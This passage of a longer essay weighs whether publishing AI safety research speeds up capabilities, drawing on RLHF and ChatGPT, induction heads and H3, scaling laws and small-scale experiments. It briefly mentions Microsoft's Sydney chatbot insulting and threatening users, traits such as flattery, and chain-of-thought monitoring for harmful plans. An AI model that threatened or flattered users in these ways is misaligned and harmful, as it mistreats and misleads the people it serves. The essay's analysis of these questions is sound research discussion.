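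These figures are based on the assumption that forecasters are as accurate on pairs that include a key insight as on ordinary pairs, which may not be true. A very large difference in importance could be easier to see than a small one. But a key insight may look unlike anything the forecaster has learned from, or its importance may depend on later developments that nobody expects.

Tests on ordinary pairs can't show which of these is right because they rarely include a key insight. If one paper in 10,000 contains a key insight, a test of 1,000 random pairs (2,000 papers) has an 18 percent chance of including at least one. Even if it does, getting that pair wrong lowers the score by a tenth of a percentage point. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their pairwise test does not measure how well a model can rank a large pool of papers.

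In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) used their model to rank 62,555 papers posted online in early 2024 by predicted citations within two years, based on the papers' titles, abstracts and dates. The top 5 percent of its ranking received 36.7 percent of all the citations, compared with 23.4 percent for GPT-4o's top 5 percent. That is far better than chance, and could save a lot of time for someone looking for papers worth reading.

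The model is much less helpful for finding a single exceptional paper. The correlation between its ranking and the actual one was 0.58. If predictions and outcomes follow a joint bell curve on a suitable scale, the most cited paper in the pool would typically come around 350th in the model's ranking. A reader would need to go through roughly the top 7,000 papers to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. The model's actual accuracy at the extreme top could be better or worse than a bell curve implies.

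Li and Jacobson also tried to predict PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from highly cited papers and which earlier studies found better than ordinary citation counts at identifying milestone papers. Their model predicted PageRank less well than ordinary citations, with five-year correlations of 0.47 and 0.62 respectively for papers from 2021. Both figures may be too high, because the system processed the abstracts with a language model built years later, which may have picked up some information about which papers became famous.

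A proper test would give forecasters every machine-learning paper from some period, with no information about what happened next, and ask for a short list of those likely to greatly improve the most capable AI systems. The testers would later compare the list with estimates of compute-equivalent gain instead of citations, counting both the key insights the forecasters missed and the ordinary papers they listed. One could run this test on old papers with a language model trained only on text written before June 2017, which would contain no evidence of the transformer's success.

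But key insights are so rare that even this test would be imprecise. The history of language models suggests a rate of one key insight in 35,000 papers, so a pool would need about 350,000 papers to contain ten. If a forecaster identified five of the ten, the true success rate could still be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent.

Forecasts of medium-sized improvements are easier to test because those improvements are more common. Before publishing, safety researchers could write down how likely they think a paper is to help capabilities, and by how much. Authors know things that reviewers and forecasting models don't, such as which experiments they left out and what they plan to try next. A few years later, someone could check whether the papers that worried their authors most had led to more improvements of, say, 1.2× or 2×. If not, there is little reason to trust authors to recognize a key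 insight. Accurate forecasts would be encouraging, although an improvement that resembles earlier ones is probably easier to predict than something like the transformer.

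## Why small experiments can miss a large effect

An author who can't tell whether an idea would help capabilities could test it. Safety researchers often do, but usually on small models, which are cheap to train and easier to study. A method that does worse in every small test can still do better in large models if it improves slightly faster with compute. *Position* (2025), which argues for requiring frontier labs to release small versions of their models, gives two reasons to expect safety findings from small models to carry over to large ones. Models represent information in increasingly similar ways as they grow, and their abilities improve smoothly with size. But two methods can both improve smoothly and still change rank as models grow.

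### Two loss curves that cross

Suppose the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.05 with an old method and −0.06 with a new one, and the two curves cross at 10^20 operations. If C is the compute that the old method uses, the formula for compute-equivalent gain becomes:

gain from the new method = (C / 10^20)^(1/6)

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.5. The model sizes in the table assume 20 tokens of training text per parameter, roughly the ratio given by the Chinchilla rule.

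| Compute used by the old method | Approximate model size (parameters) | Compute the new method needs for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 9 million | 4.6 times as much |
| 10^18 | 90 million | 2.2 times as much |
| 10^20 | 900 million | the same |
| 10^22 | 9 billion | 2.2 times less |
| 10^24 | 90 billion | 4.6 times less |

An H100, a chip that many labs use for training, can do at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that rate, 10^18 operations take about 40 minutes, 10^20 take three days and 10^24 take nearly 80 years. A safety researcher with one chip could therefore run dozens of experiments at 10^18 operations each. In all of them, the new method would appear to more than double the compute needed for training, and the researcher would reasonably report that it makes models worse.

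A careful researcher might notice that the gap is closing. The new method's reducible loss is 9.6 percent higher at 10^16 operations but only 4.7 percent higher at 10^18. Extending this trend correctly predicts that the curves cross at 10^20. But if each measurement could be off by one percentage point, the predicted crossing could be anywhere from about 10^19 to 10^22.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that important innovations are hard to identify early if their gains grow with compute. Such an innovation may look modest in small models, and developers may have to use a lot of compute before they see its value. Some methods might even hurt small models and help large ones. Limits on compute would then make it harder to discover better methods as well as to benefit from them.

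Their measurements support the claim that some innovations bring only modest gains at small scale better than the claim that some do harm there. On their fitted curves, the transformer already needed about seven times less compute than an LSTM at 10^16 operations. Someone with a single chip would have badly underestimated the transformer but wouldn't have rejected it. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) counts the transformer among innovations that provide little or no benefit without a lot of compute, which doesn't fit this sevenfold saving.

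Josephson's other example, multi-query attention, is a better one. It reduces the memory that attention needs, which hardly matters in a small model. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models. Its benefits weren't obvious then, but developers of several large models later adopted it. When Josephson's team tried it on a model with 165 million parameters, it saved no training compute.

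### The two years before the Chinchilla correction

Labs made an expensive mistake because of small experiments. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for scaling the number of parameters in proportion to compute to the power 0.73. A lab following it with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. In March 2022, the Chinchilla paper corrected the power to 0.50, which makes both the model and the text 3.2 times as large for the same increase in compute.

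The formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive for the correction gives these gains at different scales:

| Training compute (operations) | Gain from the correction |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6× |
| 10^18 | 1.1× |
| 10^19 | 1.0× |
| 10^20 | 1.2× |
| 10^22 | 3.4× |
| 10^24 | 18× |

The two rules almost agree at around 10^19 operations, within the range Kaplan and colleagues studied. Someone who proposed the correction in 2020 and tested it at that scale would have found almost no benefit.

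Meanwhile, labs trained very large models on too little text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compared DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, with the company's earlier model Gopher, which has 280 billion. Both were trained with the same amount of compute, but Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text and did better on a wide range of tests. It also beat a 530-billion-parameter model from other developers.

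Labs had been training models large enough to be affected by the mistake, but to find it, somebody had to compare different ways of dividing the compute. The DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 models to do so, the largest with over 16 billion parameters.

Better small experiments might also have revealed the error in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute much of the error to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's count left out the embeddings, the table that turns pieces of text into lists of numbers, which makes up a large part of a small model. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study with small models and Kaplan's way of counting, they got an exponent close to Kaplan's.

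In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 rule and found three causes of its disagreement with the Chinchilla rule: the compute used by the last layer, the length of the warmup at the start of training, and training settings that need to change with model size. After correcting for these, they got excellent agreement with the Chinchilla rule. The error could therefore be detected in small models, but it still misled leading labs for about two years. A safety team that tests a side effect for a week at one scale is unlikely to catch a similar error.

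### How many design changes hold up

Published improvements to the transformer often fail when other people test them. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Fedus, Narang and colleagues, 2021) tested dozens of them in the same codebase, on a model with 223 million parameters. Most brought no meaningful improvement. About 15 variants ended training with a lower loss than the standard design, roughly half of them by less than 1 percent. Most of the successful changes were minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had used the same codebase.

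Errors in the new code probably don't explain the failures. The researchers asked the developers of 12 techniques to check it, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. Poor tuning could explain some failures, since the researchers used the same training settings for nearly every variant. But when they tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer, none matched the ordinary transformer.

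Leading open models now use several ideas that did well in the study, including SwiGLU (an activation function), a simpler kind of normalization, and mixture-of-experts designs. An experiment on a fairly small model therefore identified useful ideas, including one whose advantage probably grows with scale.

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs in sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters and found that the best design changed with scale. The Evolved Transformer, found by an automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary transformer below 20 million parameters (2.45 against 2.47), but a higher loss above two billion (1.55 against 1.49). The ordinary transformer improved fastest with scale, even though other designs beat it at particular sizes. Someone who compared only the smallest models could have picked a design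 that does worse at larger sizes.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues tested 19 changes on models with 1.2 billion parameters, using 12 sets of questions. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that two changes clearly helped and five clearly hurt. They couldn't confidently distinguish the other 12 from the ordinary model.

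They then tried 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. Three made training break down, including one of the two clear winners, which failed in all three attempts. Seven that had looked at least slightly helpful still beat the ordinary model, and two harmful ones were still harmful, but the order of the seven changed a lot. The best change at 1.2 billion parameters came sixth, and the new leader was one whose result in the smaller test had been indistinguishable from the ordinary model's. Most changes had only one run, so some of this reordering may be chance.

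These results suggest that a small test is better at showing whether a change helps than how much it helps. But the larger runs used only about 2.5 times as much compute as the smaller ones, far less than the millionfold increase from 10^18 to 10^24 operations. Two of the changes that hurt, hyper-connections and attention residuals, had reportedly helped in much larger models. These methods could help only at large scale, or they could have failed here because Zhao and colleagues used a simplified version of hyper-connections and didn't tune the training settings for either method.

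Promising gains often shrink with scale. Optimizers are the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Developers of new ones often claim to train models up to twice as fast as with AdamW, the usual choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues found that many of these claims came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely used setup, adjusting only AdamW's learning rate made training twice as fast. Compared with well-tuned AdamW, the best new optimizers were up to 1.4 times as fast for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. Muon, which the commenter on Byrnes's post had credited with a gain of about 2×, was among these optimizers.

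A defender of publishing can therefore argue that a small improvement reported in a safety paper will probably be even smaller at the frontier. We can learn much less from this evidence about ideas that fail small tests but would succeed in large ones, because hardly anyone pays to scale up a failure. Such ideas may be very rare, or common but mostly undiscovered.

### What better small experiments can show

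Small experiments are unreliable partly because they are poorly tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters, trying different combinations of settings such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations per model size, they saw no reliable relationship between loss and scale. With 64 the relationship was clear, and with 256 it was accurate enough to predict the loss of somewhat larger models. Larger models were also easier to tune, as the share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent at 134 million.

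This much tuning is practical in small models because each run takes little compute. Compute grows with the square of model size if the amount of training text grows in proportion, so a single run at one billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs at 4 million. Lourie and colleagues used hundreds of small runs to study whether a transformer should apply normalization before or after each block, a question that took the field nearly three years to settle. They reached the accepted answer, which is to apply it before, with about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs.

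The researchers still couldn't rule out that the two designs' loss curves cross. When they estimated a separate irreducible loss for each design, the curves predicted that normalizing after each block would do better at scales beyond those they tested. When they assumed the same irreducible loss for both, normalizing before each block stayed ahead. They preferred normalizing before each block partly because it was easier to tune and did better in the range they had measured. Their predictions worked over about a tenfold range, but predictions further out depended mainly on the irreducible loss, which can be estimated only very imprecisely from small models.

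A safety team could check for side effects the same way, by tuning both methods thoroughly at several sizes and measuring whether the gap between them grows or shrinks. If the new method's disadvantage shrank as size increased, that would be a reason for concern, even if the new method lost every comparison.

### Who finds out first

Major innovations don't always take much compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All the training runs in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips, which a single H100 could now do in just over a day. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the total compute OpenAI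 used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s.

This supports the critic's claim that a small group, including a safety team, could produce a key insight. But Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each innovation, leaving out failed attempts, earlier work and later tests in large models, which often use far more compute. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the amount used for new innovations has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

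A lab is unlikely to use a new idea in an expensive training run until it has tested the idea at a fairly large scale. The lab that pays for this test learns first whether the idea works, and can keep the result secret. If a safety paper contains only a small experiment, other labs still have to pay for the larger test themselves. The paper can still lead labs to adopt the idea sooner, but only if it persuades somebody to test it.

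Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might improve, has argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and don't need a frontier-sized run for each idea. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That may be enough to reveal a gain that grows with scale. So the labs can probably identify an important idea well before they use it in a full training run, even though the safety researcher who published it can't.

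Language models may reduce the compute these tests need. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the settings, code and first fifth of a training run and asked them to predict the rest. They scored the forecasts on a scale where 0 means no better than repeating the last value and 1 is perfect. On smooth loss curves, the best model scored 0.66, barely ahead of the 0.62 of a good curve-fitting program given only the numbers. On the noisier curves from reinforcement learning (training by reward), the best model scored 0.43 and the program 0.13. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

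In one experiment, models forecast the results of runs that differed in a code change, but they saw only the part of each run before the change took effect. Two models correctly ranked all 36 pairs of runs by using a description of the change. A lab could use such forecasts to stop unpromising runs early and test more ideas with the same chips. But these forecasts predict only how a run will end at its own size, not whether a method that does worse than another at 10^18 operations would do better at 10^24.

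A hidden advantage therefore has two opposite effects on the expected harm from publishing. The author's disappointing experiment is only weak evidence that the idea has no value, but labs are also less likely to try it. In the critic's original example, the average speedup was 26 minutes per paper. If all the key insights in that example looked bad in small tests and labs scaled up only 1 percent of such ideas, the average would fall to 16 seconds.

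A lab with spare chips would be more likely to test the idea despite poor results in small experiments if the paper gave a convincing theoretical reason to expect better results in large models. Safety researchers who study how networks work may be able to supply that reason.

Growth in compute also limits how long such an idea can stay hidden. Forethought points out that if a method's gain grows with scale, even a clumsy version will eventually beat a well-tuned rival. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, a badly built one might need 100 times less compute than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times less, but researchers would still notice. On this view, the insights that contribute most at the frontier are also the hardest to overlook for long, so a paper that reveals one early may bring its discovery forward by less time than the size of its eventual gain suggests. This holds only if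 somebody tries the idea in a large model, which is less likely after it has failed in small ones.

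## Whether safety research has produced major capability insights

The critic's remaining premise is that safety research can produce a key insight. The strongest candidate so far is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgments of their behavior. Safety researchers developed it, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT.

### How safety researchers developed RLHF

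To use RLHF, developers show people two outputs from a model, A and B, and ask which is better. They then train a second network, called a reward model, to give each output a score r that predicts these choices:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to train the original model to produce high-scoring outputs. A reward model can score far more outputs than people could, which makes the method affordable.

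In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) traces his interest in RLHF to a post he wrote in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to evaluate a system's actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of complicated actions, and a dangerous system might do harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. But the fixes that interested him also required models to learn from expensive human judgments. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 considered that impractical, so he joined OpenAI to try to show that it could work.

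The first RLHF project, in 2017, used the method on simulated robots and Atari video games, and it worked surprisingly well. In mid-2017, before the transformer came out, Christiano and a colleague also tried it on an LSTM language model, but the results didn't look promising enough to scale up. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving began applying RLHF to language models in 2018 and finished its first project in 2019. A follow-up paper then brought the method close to being usable in OpenAI's products. The LSTM experiment suggests that RLHF had little commercial value until a good language model was available.

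### What RLHF added to GPT-3

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained to predict text from the internet, so it might respond to a question with more questions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's outputs. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate the written answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then trained a reward model on the rankings and used it in reinforcement learning to produce InstructGPT.

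The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. OpenAI trained all sizes of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so the full model took about 135 times as much compute as the 1.3-billion-parameter version. By this measure, InstructGPT's additional training had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 100×. For the largest model, it used less than 2 percent as much compute as GPT-3's original training.

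Other measures improved less or got worse. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 when answering from a supplied text (21 percent of the time, against 41). But its first versions did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training. The training seems mainly to have made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use. The 100× figure is therefore hard to compare with the transformer's gain, which Gundlach and colleagues measured by how well models predict text.

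Large gains from inexpensive additions to a finished model are also fairly common. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) found such gains for most of the techniques it reviewed, including letting a model use tools and picking the best of several answers.

Comparing InstructGPT with plain GPT-3 exaggerates what RLHF contributed, because labs had other ways to make models follow instructions. One was supervised fine-tuning alone, and the contractors preferred the full InstructGPT to a model trained that way 73 percent of the time. Google researchers and others had also fine-tuned models on large collections of tasks phrased as instructions. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two of these collections, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT nearly four times out of five.

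Ouyang and colleagues attributed much of that last difference to the tasks. The public datasets consisted largely of tasks a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers wanted. About 57 percent was open-ended writing and brainstorming. OpenAI could train on those customers' prompts, so part of InstructGPT's advantage came from data that rivals couldn't get by reading a paper.

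Safety researchers were not the only ones to use human feedback as a reward. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier work on dialogue, translation and story generation, much of it from outside AI safety. Someone else would probably have combined the pieces eventually, but it's much less clear when.

### How much ChatGPT sped up AI

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano argued that RLHF had done little to speed up AI, because imitating good examples works nearly as well and others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress in that period by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These guesses are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

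He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have gained less time than it seems, because people would have underestimated language models for longer and then increased their spending more abruptly once they noticed the mistake.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, was baffled by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion in additional investment in AI, and attributed at least half of that to RLHF, which he saw as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved considerably since GPT-3.

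Christiano at first found the $10 billion estimate unreasonable. He argued that similar estimates for GPT-3, OpenAI's existence, decisions at Google and everything else that mattered would add up to far more than the actual variation in AI investment. A commenter pointed out that counterfactual effects can add up to more than the total. For example, if a company would not exist without both of its founders, each founder's effect is the whole company. Christiano also found a flaw in his own objection. He had added up the effects of independent causes, when he should have added up their variances. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion.

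Habryka turned out to be counting investment very broadly, at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Christiano accepted an increase of 2 to 5 percent, but they still disagreed about how much time that increase represented.

| Estimate by | What it covers | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | a few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
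| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka expected the new money to go more directly into building very powerful AI, with perhaps three to five times the usual effect per dollar. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft. If at least half of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF, Habryka's estimate implies that RLHF sped up AI by at least four to eight weeks.

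Much of the remaining disagreement is about what OpenAI could have released without RLHF. Christiano thought that a chatbot trained on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't realized how good language models had become. He said that, of two earlier OpenAI models, the one trained with a reward model was only modestly better than the one fine-tuned on highly rated outputs. One user who had tried the latter found ChatGPT much better at dialogue.

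Habryka and Christiano soon also disagreed about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which came out in February 2023 and insulted and threatened some of its users. Habryka relied on an outside commentator's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the next best method produced a chatbot too unreliable to sell. Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

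Another commenter suggested that the two methods might produce similarly good answers, but RLHF might be better at preventing bad ones. This seems plausible, and it would matter a lot to a company worried about its reputation. A modest difference on ordinary prompts doesn't show how a chatbot will behave when thousands of people try to provoke it. But Sydney is weak evidence for this because the account of its training is a guess.

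Habryka also doubted that other labs were close to developing RLHF. He said the only other lab with its own version was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. DeepMind had also described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022, but Irving had moved to DeepMind by then and helped develop it, so it was hardly an independent discovery. Christiano expected that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman was also partly motivated by safety.

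*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a response to Christiano's post from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls it dangerous to argue that capability work matters little if others would soon do the same work. The argument can be correct for each person who uses it and still mislead the group. Suppose three labs each publish an idea because the other two soon would. Each lab's own effect is small, but together they speed up its publication by however long a fourth lab would have taken.

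The average speedup per safety paper depends heavily on how much RLHF sped up AI. Suppose safety researchers had published 3,000 papers by the end of 2022, though the number varies greatly with what one counts as safety research. If RLHF sped up AI by four to eight weeks and nothing else in those papers had any effect, the average is 13 to 27 minutes per paper, close to the 26 minutes in the critic's original example. If RLHF sped up AI by four days, the average is about two minutes, close to the defender's estimate of a minute and a half. The rule of three requires a record with no breakthroughs, so anyone who counts RLHF as one can't use it.

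Christiano and Habryka made these estimates before labs released reasoning models, which they also train with reinforcement learning. If the tools and experience that labs gained from RLHF helped them build reasoning models sooner, the total effect was larger.

### Induction heads and Hungry Hungry Hippos

The usual example from interpretability is H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), a language-model design that drew on Anthropic's research into induction heads. These are attention operations in a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. If a story has mentioned "Harry Potter" and "Harry" appears again, an induction head makes "Potter" a likely next word. The Anthropic researchers argued that induction heads account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

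In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues investigated why state-space models, which have a fixed-size memory, were worse at language than transformers. They turned the induction-head finding into a test in which a small model had to recall which symbol had followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. A transformer got every answer right, while two existing state-space models got 36 and 7 percent. A second test, associative recall, came from a 2016 paper on neural-network memory rather than from safety research. It required the model to remember several pairs of symbols, and the same two state-space models scored 86 and 78 percent.

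Fu and colleagues concluded that state-space models needed to get better at remembering what followed a particular symbol and at comparing symbols far apart in a text. H3 therefore combines a memory of the most recent symbols with one that can hold information until the end of the text. It compares symbols by multiplying the contents of these memories with other signals computed from the text. H3 scored 100 percent on the first test and 99.8 percent on the second. Fu and colleagues thus borrowed a test of what a good design must be able to do from interpretability, rather than the design.

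They then trained models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary text and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A transformer scored 20.6.

| Design | Perplexity without attention | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | not given |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 closed most of the gap between the older designs and the transformer. But only the versions with two attention layers beat the transformer, and the H3 version was barely better than the Gated State Spaces version. Attention can already do what the induction-head test measures, so the improvements based on that test added little once a model had some attention.

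The gains were also modest at larger sizes. On one large collection of text, an H3 hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters had a perplexity of 6.0. GPT-Neo, an open transformer, scored 6.2 at the same size and 5.7 with 2.7 billion parameters. By interpolation, GPT-Neo would have needed roughly 1.3 times as many parameters to match the hybrid, which corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.3×. Gundlach and colleagues measured a larger gain from a newer way of encoding word positions. The hybrid could also generate text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer.

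H3 never became a standard design, but it had successors. One of them, a 2023 design called Hyena, also drew on the research into induction heads. Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead developers, later co-developed Mamba, which simplified H3's layers. Mamba's developers also tested it on an induction-head task. The large hybrids that Alibaba and Moonshot released in 2025 combine ideas from Mamba with older research on linear attention, which approximates attention with less computation and had also inspired H3.

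Safety research thus influenced some large, widely used models, but it's hard to say how much difference it made. Several groups were already trying to improve state-space models, and the associative recall test might have led them to a similar design anyway.

Commentators disagree about H3 partly because they expect different things from interpretability. Some see H3 as an early sign of what will happen as the field succeeds. One of them argued that researchers who try to understand everything about a network will mostly discover things that help capabilities, because capabilities are easier to improve and more people work on them. This commentator would rather researchers studied what models value.

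Lawrence Chan replied that developers had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but that as far as Chan knew, none had lasted in the best models. The large hybrids that appeared later weaken this point somewhat. Chan also argued that anyone who thinks interpretability has achieved little for safety should be equally doubtful that it will achieve much for capabilities.

### Interpretability at the leading labs since 2025

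Recent interpretability research has mostly helped labs detect or change particular behaviors. In 2025, for example, Anthropic researchers found activity patterns in small open models that correspond to traits such as flattery, and used them to identify training data likely to produce those traits. Pachocki compares interpretability to neuroscience, which can explain small mechanisms but not the whole system. He thinks it is promising to train monitors that can directly access a network's internals. Such work may make a model more pleasant or trustworthy, but there is no clear public case from 2025 or 2026 in which interpretability made a frontier model much more capable.

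Labs might not tell anyone if their safety research produced a major capability insight. Tan (2026), in *Labs' unpublishable alignment science*, guesses that labs have alignment research they can never publish because it would reveal too much about how they train their models. If so, the public record understates how often safety research helps capabilities. It also means that a safety researcher at a leading lab can speed up frontier AI development without publishing anything, because colleagues can use the researcher's discoveries in the lab's next model.

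### Whether scaling laws count

The critic has a stronger case if scaling laws count as safety research. These formulas, which Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, predict how a model's loss falls with more compute, parameters and training text. Several of these researchers were worried about the risks of AI and later helped found Anthropic. Knowing what larger models will be like can help people prepare for them.

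But the scaling-law formulas also gave labs a reason to spend much more on training and a way to decide how to spend it, and they don't make models safer. If only research meant to make AI safer can have a capability externality, whether scaling laws count depends on the researchers' motives, which were probably mixed. The case for counting GPT-3, which OpenAI released a few months later, is even weaker, because its developers were deliberately building a more capable model. Christiano thinks there is a better case that safety-minded people did harm by helping to train language models than through RLHF.

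Others were close behind on scaling laws, or ahead. Researchers at Baidu published similar formulas in 2017, and Pachocki writes that OpenAI became convinced of the value of scaling around then, after seeing steady returns in several projects. The 2020 paper probably mattered most because it stated precisely and persuasively what OpenAI had already concluded.

### Chan's reply to the heavy-tail argument

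In response to the heavy-tail argument, Chan accepts that an absence of examples doesn't prove the expected harm is low. But Chan thinks anyone making the argument still needs to give a plausible account of how safety research would produce a large insight, and to explain why ideas deserve so much credit for AI progress when most proposed ideas were useless or misleading.

Chan starts from the expectation that research aimed at one goal will usually contribute more to that goal than to another. Chan argues that critics who think the safety field is too small to have produced many major capability insights would also have to believe that it has produced little good safety research. For critics who know of such insights but consider them too dangerous to name, Chan suggests having a trusted third party check them.

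The critic can at least partly explain how safety research might produce major capability insights. The people who developed RLHF wanted models to do what users intend, and customers will pay for the same thing. An explanation of what attention does gave H3's designers a target for an alternative. Chan also mentions, without endorsing, the possibility that capability researchers tinker too much and think too little. But nothing safety researchers have found by any of these routes clearly compares with the transformer. Even Habryka's estimate of the speedup from all of ChatGPT is two to four months, while the transformer paper may have brought its design forward by about a year.

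Chan frames credit in terms of Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing up the value of a joint result. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. Suppose a capability gain requires an idea and a lab with enough chips to use it. If one researcher has the idea, the researcher and the lab each get half the credit. If three researchers have it independently, the lab gets three quarters and each researcher gets a twelfth. By this method, attributing the entire gain to the idea gives it too much credit, especially when simultaneous discovery is likely.

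However, if the sole discoverer of an idea withholds it, the whole gain is delayed, even if the idea deserves only half the credit. To argue that publishing is harmful, the critic therefore needs to show only that AI progress would have been delayed for a long time without the ideas, not that ideas deserve most of the credit for it.

Pachocki's account of OpenAI's experience seems to conflict with Chan's expectation that safety research will mostly help safety. Pachocki writes that the company's concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has been "very intertwined with general AI progress," and gives two examples. One is RLHF, which Pachocki calls key to training early AI assistants. The other is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of harmful plans. In that case, a capability advance helped safety research, because there was little reasoning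 to read until OpenAI built reasoning models.

So this account adds no new case of safety research producing a capability insight. It also covers only work that succeeded at OpenAI, and methods useful enough for the company to adopt are probably more closely tied to its products than most safety research is.

Pachocki also distinguishes between getting a model to pursue the goals people give it and getting it to act on good values in unfamiliar situations. Pachocki says the first has been extremely relevant in practice. RLHF is largely a method for doing it, and every company that sells an AI assistant has a reason to work on this problem, with or without safety researchers.

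## Deciding what to publish when the harm is rare and large

A safety paper that might speed up AI might also make it safer, so its author has to weigh one chance against the other. The critic's argument about rare key insights applies to both. If a few papers cause most of the harm, a few may also supply most of the benefit, since the factors behind a safety method's success multiply too. A defender of publishing can therefore argue that estimates based on ordinary papers understate the benefits of safety research as well as the harm.

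### Comparing the two tails

This objection is sound, but rare large benefits don't automatically cancel out rare large harms. In the critic's example, one safety paper in 10,000 brings AI forward by six months. If a month of faster AI does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, the average paper does as much harm as losing 4.4 hours of safety progress. If one paper in 1,000 moves safety research forward by six months, the average benefit is also 4.4 hours, which equals the harm. Publishing does twice as much good as harm if the rate of such insights is one paper in 500, but five times as much harm as good if it is one in 5,000.

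Nobody has measured either rate, and the shapes of the tails matter too. Suppose harm and benefit, measured in comparable units, both follow Pareto distributions. Harm has a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 1.1, while benefit has a minimum of 2 and an exponent of 1.5, which gives it a lighter tail. The median benefit is then 3.2 and the median harm is 1.9, so publishing a typical paper looks worthwhile, but the average benefit is 6 and the average harm is 11.

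Kokotajlo and Oprea examine the same problem in charity in *Counterproductive Altruism*. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of helping that do the most good, relies on the idea that the best charities achieve far more than average ones. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the reasons to expect a few enormous successes are also reasons to expect a few enormous failures. A type of project can then do harm overall even if almost every project of that type does good.

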